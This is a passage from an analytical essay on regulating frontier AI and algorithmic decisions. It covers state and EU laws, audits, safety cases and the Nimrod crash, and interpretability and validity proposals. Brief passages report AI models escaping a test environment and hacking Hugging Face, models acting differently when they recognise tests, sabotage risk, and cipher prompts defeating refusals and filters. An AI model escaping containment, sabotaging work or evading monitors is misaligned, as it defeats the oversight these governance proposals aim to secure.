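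The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53's requirement as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". The penalty for one violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered developer's annual revenue, since the law covers only companies that take in more than $500 million.

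### What an Illinois auditor checks

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from transparency to verification. The auditor must be competent in the safety of frontier models, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It can, however, require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid copying.

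The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. An auditor with this access could have examined how OpenAI reached its conclusion about GPT-5.3-Codex, and could catch a company that reported tests it never ran.

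But an audit of the company with the 50 questions would confirm that its staff asked them, that the model answered 44, and that the release followed the framework. The auditor could add that the threshold is absurd, but the law does not require an opinion on it. The company could then truthfully describe its framework as independently audited, and many readers would take that to mean its models are safe.

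The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill sets penalties for violations, including failing to have an audit or breaking a framework, of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. This gives developers a reason to promise less. A commitment to "consider" a risk is much harder to break than a commitment to release a model only when safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Under the stricter commitment, the auditor has to examine whether the safeguards did so.

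### Europe's power to test the model

In the European Union, officials can examine the model as well as the document. The AI Act has separate rules for *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. It presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must evaluate these models and assess and mitigate their risks, rather than only describe their approach to mitigation.

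In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that providers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter write a framework, set and justify criteria for acceptable risk, and agree not to proceed with a model that fails them. They send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model and normally have independent evaluators test the model too. The public may see only a summary. One document can serve both the AI Act and SB 53. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers the risks that both laws define.

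Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the provider's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The evaluators can have access through a programming interface or to the source code. The Commission can require the provider to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

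The Commission could therefore have its own biologists test the model that answered 44 questions, and the company could not defend itself just by showing that it had followed its framework. The Commission would still have to decide how much risk is too much, because the code leaves providers to propose the criteria, and neither the code nor the Act states a tolerable probability of disaster.

### How a safety case works

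None of these laws requires a company to set out a complete argument that its model is safe. Other dangerous industries do this in a *safety case*. The UK Ministry of Defence, which uses safety cases for military equipment, defines one as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that provides a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. It has three parts, as in this invented example for an AI model:

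- *Claim*: fewer than one in 5,000 requests for help with a biological weapon will get a useful answer.
- *Argument*: a request has to get past two safeguards. The model's training makes it refuse, and a separate filter blocks dangerous answers that the model gives anyway.
- *Evidence*: in tests on a large set of harmful requests, the model failed to refuse 1 per cent, and the filter, tested separately on answers to the same set, missed 1 per cent.

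The developer multiplies the two failure rates, 0.01 × 0.01, and gets one in 10,000, which is well within the claimed limit. A reviewer repeats both tests, gets the same rates and checks the multiplication.

The case may still be wrong, because the two safeguards can fail on the same requests. Let $M$ be the event that the model answers and $F$ the event that the filter misses the answer. The chance that a request gets through is

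$$P(M \text{ and } F) = P(M)\,P(F \mid M).$$

Suppose requests written in a simple cipher tend to defeat both safeguards, so that the filter misses half of the answers the model should have refused to give. The chance that a harmful request gets through is then 0.01 × 0.5, or one in 200, so 500 out of 100,000 get through instead of 10. Both measurements were accurate, but the argument relied on the unwritten assumption that the safeguards fail independently. To find it, the reviewer had to ask what would make the conclusion false and then test the two safeguards together.

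Small doubts also add up. If a case depends on ten steps, a reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are true is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 per cent. The reviewer could reasonably approve every step and still have about a 40 per cent chance of approving a case with at least one false step.

A third kind of failure is omitting a risk. If the developer never considered cyberattacks, the case will contain no weak step about them for a reviewer to object to, even one who checks every line.

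### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence had accepted the aircraft's safety case the year before. BAE Systems had done most of the work on it, a ministry team had managed and finished it, and the defence company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser.

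Fuel had most likely reached a very hot air duct near one of the tanks. The safety case had considered fire in that part of the aircraft but rated a fuel leak there as "improbable", meaning it might happen to one or two aircraft in the life of the fleet. The RAF's board of inquiry found that the fleet had averaged about 40 fuel leaks a year between 2000 and 2005. The argument had the right form, and anyone who accepted the rating would have accepted the conclusion, but the ministry's own maintenance records contradicted the rating.

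Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, published his review of the disaster in October 2009. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified when it presented the safety case as complete. QinetiQ had supported the sign-off without properly checking BAE Systems' work. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

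Haddon-Cave traced much of the failure to a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, since it had flown for more than 30 years. People who already believed this treated the safety case as paperwork. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, with the operators closely involved in writing them. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would look for dangers instead of trying to prove safety.

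Mistakes in an AI safety case could be harder to find than the mistake in the Nimrod safety case, even for a diligent reviewer. Engineers knew how fuel burns, and the evidence that contradicted the Nimrod case was already on file. An AI developer may have no equivalent records for a new ability, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A case that relies on monitors reading the model's chain of thought also depends on that written reasoning revealing what matters for safety.

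### OpenAI's safety cases and its outside assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" for this documentation and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaved.

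OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how, by 18 November, the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before its staff could use a research model, and again before release. This covers a period that public frameworks tend to neglect. A safety case written before training continues can still change what the company builds, but any changes proposed the week before a launch have to be weighed against the launch date.

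Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* had announced that four outside organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment (whether they pursue the goals that people intend), its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's protocols provide for a secure workspace on its premises, discussions with employees, a procedure for disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and rules on publication. Assessors who can question staff might learn of a fault missing from the documents. But OpenAI runs the programme voluntarily, and a negative assessment would not by itself give any official the power to stop a release.

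In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work or contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with that conclusion, though not with every argument for it. Its reviewers could question Anthropic's staff and read material withheld from the public, so they could test the reasoning and judge whether the redactions hid anything important. But they relied on the company for most facts about how it had trained, used and monitored its models. If any of that information had been as wrong as the Nimrod's leak rating, a careful reading of the argument might not have revealed the error.

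### A record for later standards

Nobody yet knows what an adequate framework would contain, and this is the best argument for starting with publication. If California had fixed a passing score for dangerous abilities in 2025, better models and better tests would soon have made it obsolete. Published frameworks let researchers compare thresholds across companies and notice when a company lowers its thresholds. Illinois will require companies to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable form, to make their claims easier to verify. Legislators can later turn the best practices into requirements, and a company that already follows those practices will find it hard to argue that they are impossible.

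Events in 2026 partly support this. In late July two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The incident triggered no duty under California's SB 53. The law's definition of a critical safety incident generally requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, unless a model deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Even stealing a model's weights does not count if nobody is hurt. In August OpenAI, which had opposed California's first attempt at such a law in 2024, asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training. It also announced support for California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

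The state learned of a serious gap within eight months of SB 53 taking effect because OpenAI chose to disclose an incident that the law did not require it to report. A record that leaves out near misses will make weak safeguards look better than they are and will be a poor basis for standards.

Critics of the documents can also point to the Nimrod, where producing a safety case replaced the search for dangers. State law could encourage the same substitution, because it penalises companies for failing to publish a document or breaking a promise in it, but not for setting a weak threshold. A company can reduce its legal risk by spending more on drafting, whereas spending the money on harder tests may reveal a problem that it then has to disclose. Both arguments can hold. Publication can produce useful evidence for later standards, but only if legislators write them, and until then it mainly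 rewards companies for keeping their documents in order.

Three proposals in Congress would give officials a more direct role. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model's release. None had become law by early December 2026. Under such a system, an official could block the model that answered 44 questions even if its developer had reported the score honestly, but the official would need a defensible view of which scores are safe.

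## Proposals to require evidence of correctness

An official who can block an AI model, or a judge who can overturn a refusal, still needs evidence to decide. Researchers have proposed several duties that would make companies and public bodies supply it. Depending on the proposal, an institution would have to justify what it claims to know about a person, use a model that people can read, or prove which rule it followed.

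### Justifying a claim before relying on it

Mukundan and colleagues propose a Validity Case, which works like a safety case for a claim about a person. The institution writes down the exact claim behind a decision, the evidence for it, the people and setting the claim covers, and what staff may do with it. The institution also states who can suspend the system and how it will reconsider past decisions if the evidence fails. An assessor then decides how much reliance the evidence supports.

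Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise patients' records for the doctors on the next shift, and claims that the summaries keep everything that matters for care overnight. To test that claim, clinicians would have to compare summaries with full records, looking for omissions and changes of meaning, such as a "possible drug reaction" that becomes a "drug allergy". A trial showing that the summaries save each doctor an hour would not support the claim. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study of 100 emergency visits in which 42 per cent of summaries by GPT-4, now an old model, contained invented material and 47 per cent omitted something clinically relevant. The average potential harm was low, so the hospital would also have to show which errors matter.

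The assessor can reach four findings, each with its own consequence. The examples are invented.

| Finding | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no clear meaning | "The summaries are high quality" | The hospital rewords or withdraws it |
| The claim is clear but the evidence is too thin | Tests covered emergency visits, not surgical wards | The hospital gathers evidence, narrows the use or waits |
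| The evidence supports a limited use | Doctors check each draft against the record | The hospital may do only that, and monitors it |
| The evidence contradicts the claim | Summaries keep dropping pending tests | The hospital suspends the use and reviews affected patients |

The best argument for this procedure is that it puts the burden of proof on the institution that holds the records, and limits what the institution may do to what it has shown. The main weakness is that it relies on the assessor's judgment. Mukundan and colleagues reject any universal accuracy threshold, so two assessors could read the same case and disagree. They accept that a completed template provides no assurance, and that consistency between assessors still needs to be tested. The Nimrod's safety case was flawed even though it had an independent adviser.

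An older proposal would give a similar right to the person concerned. In 2019 Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, proposed it for "high-risk" inferences, which invade privacy, damage reputation, or are hard to verify although important decisions depend on them. Before a company could use such inferences at scale, it would have to explain:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
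2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision;
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could use these answers to challenge the inference. In the Austrian case, the scoring company would have had to justify using CK's address and show that its method predicted payment. Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that Europe needs a new right because the Court of Justice has consistently read data protection law as governing the data used in a decision, not as guaranteeing that the decision is accurate.

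The right to reasonable inferences would be weakest against forecasts, where people need it most, because they, like CK, cannot disprove a forecast as they could correct a wrong fact. If a company predicts that Jade will default within five years, she can only argue that the data are irrelevant or incomplete. Even if she succeeds, the result might not change, because Wachter and Mittelstadt would leave companies free to decide how they assess people. Writing for the Oxford Internet Institute, they also call for minimum thresholds for testing before and after deployment. A regulator could enforce a threshold more easily than judge whether an inference is "reasonable", but someone would have to set a threshold for each use.

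### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should build interpretable models instead of attaching post-hoc explanations to black boxes. If people can read the model itself, they do not need a separate explanation that could misrepresent it.

One of her examples is a points system that estimates the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. A person gets one point for being 18 to 24 at release, one for at least two earlier arrests, another for at least five, and one for any earlier arrest under a local ordinance, and loses a point for being 40 or over. A 22-year-old with three earlier arrests, none under a local ordinance, scores 2, or a risk of 73.1 per cent. If two of those arrests belong to someone else, he can work out that his score should be 1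 and his risk 50 per cent, a calculation Loomis could not have made from his COMPAS report.

Short models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. According to Rudin, COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1 per cent of the entries independently, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one mistake is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73.$$

A computer can build such models from data. It looks for the set of rules that minimises

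$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules},$$

where $\lambda$ is the accuracy that the designer will give up to remove one rule. With $\lambda = 0.01$, three rules that misclassify 34 per cent of cases score 0.37, and ten rules that misclassify 30 per cent score 0.40, so the computer prefers the three. The designer has to state the price of simplicity openly. Finding the best set is computationally hard, though, and choosing sensible inputs takes people who know the field.

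Rudin suggests two possible mandates. The stricter one would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the deployer would have to prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. It predicts that high-stakes decisions would then rarely, if ever, involve black boxes.

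How much this would reduce accuracy depends on the data. For records that fit in a table, such as credit files, the loss often seems small. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by David Hand that simple models often reached more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that generalised additive models, which add up a separate effect for each input, remain competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones. It also notes that boosted trees, which combine many decision trees and are harder to read than a single tree, generally outperform deep neural networks on tables.

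*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. It cites an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but itself compares interpretable methods only with one another. Two methods were consistently strong at predicting a number, but no method was reliably best at sorting cases into two groups, as in approving or refusing a loan. The features of a dataset gave little help in choosing a method for that task. A regulator therefore could not simply name an approved method for lenders, who would have to try several.

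Opaque models for tables are also improving. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) studies TabPFN, a model trained on a wide range of tables before it is applied to a new one, and reports that such models often outperform boosted trees. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores of 0.854 for such models and 0.828 for XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, across 49 classification datasets (95 per cent confidence interval for the gap, 0.010 to 0.047). XGBoost is also hard to interpret, so these figures do not measure how much performance is lost by choosing an interpretable model. But they mean that an old finding of "no trade-off" may not hold against the newest opaque models.

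If a readable model is only one percentage point less accurate, a lender that decides 100,000 applications will make 1,000 more mistakes. Rudin answers that readable models can become more accurate, because people notice what is wrong with them. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, different algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on fixed data. But reading the models exposed faults in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

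The stricter mandate is much harder to apply to images and text. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, though she thinks designers can build in some forms of it. A points table cannot summarise a patient's record. Someone would also have to prove that no good readable model exists, and a company's failure to find one may only mean that it did not try very hard. The weaker mandate avoids this problem because the company would publish its comparison and outsiders could try to find a better readable model.

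Neither mandate would make a model valid. The points for earlier arrests reflect where the police patrol as well as what people did. Another of Rudin's models is a list of three rules that predicts arrests about as well as COMPAS. The first rule flags men aged 18 to 20. The advantage of this approach is that anyone can see the rule and object to it, but that does not settle whether a court should use it.

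### Declaring the test and proving the rule

For black boxes that stay in use, Shanklin and colleagues want whoever evaluates an explanation to report which faithfulness test they used and justify it. Since the tests can disagree, a good result means little to a reader who does not know which one produced it. The evaluator would state which altered cases the test compares with the real one, what result counts in the explanation's favour, and how the test combines the results. They would justify the test by the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves.

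The proposal is easy to implement and makes these choices visible, so a regulator could ask a bank to defend the choices behind its credit denial notices. But a bank could pick the test with the most favorable results and then write a justification for it, unless the regulator required the declaration before the bank saw any results.

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a way to verify a decision without an explanation. They argued that seeing a program's source code is not enough for accountability, because reading code may not reveal how a complex program will behave, and an outsider cannot tell whether the published code made the decision. They also argued that seeing the code is unnecessary, because cryptography offers another way to verify decisions. Before deciding any cases, an agency publishes a *commitment*, a string of characters that fixes the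 rule without revealing it. With each decision, the agency supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets anyone confirm that the committed rule produced this result from this person's data, without learning the rule.

In theory, a proof that a decision followed a fixed rule is a stronger guarantee than a letter of reasons. With such a proof, the Houston teachers could have confirmed that SAS applied one fixed formula to everyone. But it would not have shown whether the student records were right or whether the formula measured teaching, and it would have given the teachers no reasons they could dispute. Proofs for large models can also take a great deal of computing. Kroll and colleagues discuss ways to prove that a rule has particular properties, but someone still has to decide which properties matter.

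### Tested accuracy or reasons

Under all these proposals, someone may have to choose between a system that tests well and one that people can understand. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that tested accuracy should come first in medicine. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) quotes his warning about harm to "patients whose diseases go undiagnosed" when doctors prefer a more explainable but less accurate system.

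Medical history supports the case for requiring evidence of correctness. Doctors have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for decades without knowing for certain how it works. Persuasive explanations have also led to great harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this would prevent the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong.

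Buijsman first answers London by London's own standard, outcomes. An accurate system does not always produce accurate decisions, because people have to use it. In one experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters with an 85 per cent accurate system did worse than those with a 75 per cent accurate one, apparently because they made less effort. In another experiment, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time without AI and 53.9 per cent of the time with a system that was 86 per cent accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when the system's was different.

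These results support testing people and systems together more than they support requiring explanations. Buijsman acknowledges that common forms of explanation, such as feature attributions, have produced little or no improvement, although explanations designed for a particular task have helped in a few studies. He also accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better decisions in practice, the argument from outcomes is no reason to reject it.

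Buijsman's other argument, which does not depend on outcomes, is that people can dispute the reasoning behind a decision only if they know what that reasoning was. They can then dispute it even if they accept every fact in their file and nobody can certify the right answer. Jade cannot prove that she will repay, but if she learns that the lender counted a year of parental leave as unemployment, she can argue that it should not have. Buijsman draws on philosophers who connect explanations to autonomy, democratic legitimacy and people's ability to speak up for their own interests.

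*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability partly because clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. Greater accuracy has no benefit if doctors refuse to use the system.

A well-known study of pneumonia supports both sides. Researchers built models to predict which patients would die, and a neural network was the most accurate. The models learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, which was true in the records because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the forecast to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. Testing on past records could not have revealed the problem, because the forecast was correct for those records. People noticed it because they could read the pattern in a simpler model. But the fault lay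 in using a forecast of death under existing care to decide who needed care, and a doctor could have found it by asking what the forecast meant, without seeing inside the network.

As a compromise, Buijsman proposes avoiding systems whose output is almost the decision itself and giving AI supporting roles, so that people can explain the final decision without referring to the opaque output. For example, a system could find the relevant payslips in a loan file, and a loan officer could then decide and give reasons based on them. This suits refusals of credit or parole better than it suits reading scans, where the useful output is the diagnosis. It also seems right to strike the balance differently in the two cases, because a patient and a doctor usually both want a correct diagnosis, whereas a refused applicant needs something to contest.

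### Why the evidence is hard to get

All of these proposals need a record of the truth, but sometimes there is none that everyone accepts. Mukundan and colleagues mention systems that use spending on a patient's care to measure how much care the patient needs. If two people are equally ill but one cannot get to a clinic, her care costs less, and a model that predicts spending perfectly will rank her as healthier. More spending records would not correct this, so the institution would have to measure illness directly, perhaps with clinical tests, and defend that measure too.

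A second problem is that institutions see outcomes mainly for the people they accept. Suppose a lender approves 70 per cent of applicants and 5 per cent of those default. If $r$ is the default rate that the refused applicants would have had, the rate for everyone is

$$0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3\,r.$$

Since $r$ could be anything from 0 to 1, the overall rate lies somewhere between 3.5 and 33.5 per cent, and more records of the same kind will not narrow that range. The lender could estimate $r$ by approving a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. If it lends to 500 of them and 60 default, $r$ is about 12 per cent, give or take 3 points, and the overall rate is between about 6 and 8 per cent.

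The lender has to make 60 bad loans to learn this, and a parole board could hardly release a random sample of the prisoners it considers dangerous. Sometimes decision-makers differ enough to provide a partial substitute for such experiments. If one judge releases people whom another would detain, researchers can compare the outcomes, as long as cases were assigned to judges at random.

Validation is also harder for small organisations, because they need to test as many cases as large ones. To support a claim that fewer than 1 per cent of its summaries contain a dangerous omission, a hospital needs to check about 300 randomly chosen summaries and find no such omission, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. At ten minutes each, that takes 50 hours of a clinician's time. A large hospital could easily spare the time, but a village practice might give up the tool or use it without testing. Mukundan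 and colleagues suggest that a system's supplier could share its evidence among customers. They insist that this cannot replace a justification for local use, so small organisations would still have to do some of the work.

Whoever pays the assessor may also influence the assessment. Rudin compares the makers of opaque models to the agencies that rated mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis, because both profited without being accountable for the quality of their judgments. The sellers of those investments also paid for the ratings. Illinois has forbidden developers of frontier models to make an auditor's fee depend on the result, but a developer that dislikes the result can still hire a different auditor the next year.

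There is good evidence, though from another field, that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked makes their reports more truthful. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories reduced their pollution. An AI regulator could copy the random assignment and the central fund. Rechecking would be harder, because an inspector can measure smoke from a chimney again but may have no agreed measure of "diligence".

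### What lawmakers have taken up

No legislature or regulator appears to have adopted the Validity Case, which Mukundan and colleagues published only in October 2026, or a duty to declare a faithfulness test. None seems to have adopted Rudin's stricter mandate either. The closest American example is the settlement with Earnest, which requires one student lender to ensure that its credit models are interpretable. The new guidance for American banks resembles Rudin's weaker mandate in that it suggests comparing a complex model with alternatives, but the guidance is not enforceable.

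Parts of the Validity Case already exist in separate rules and guidance. NIST's voluntary playbook recommends that developers demonstrate validity before deployment and respond when people use a system outside the conditions in which it was tested. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state their assumptions about what their data measure. A lender, for instance, would have to write down that it treats a missed phone bill as a sign of future default. This requirement, like the Act's accuracy requirement, will not apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

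Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer cannot make such a system lawful by explaining how it works. The Act's preamble cites scientific limitations of these systems.

Germany adopted something close to a right to reasonable inferences nearly a decade before Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed one. From 2010, its data protection law required credit scorers to use scientifically sound methods and data relevant to the prediction. They could not base a score on someone's address alone, and had to tell people if they used the address at all. A similar provision replaced this one in 2018, but the German court that referred the *SCHUFA* case to the EU Court of Justice doubted whether the GDPR allowed Germany to make such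 a rule.
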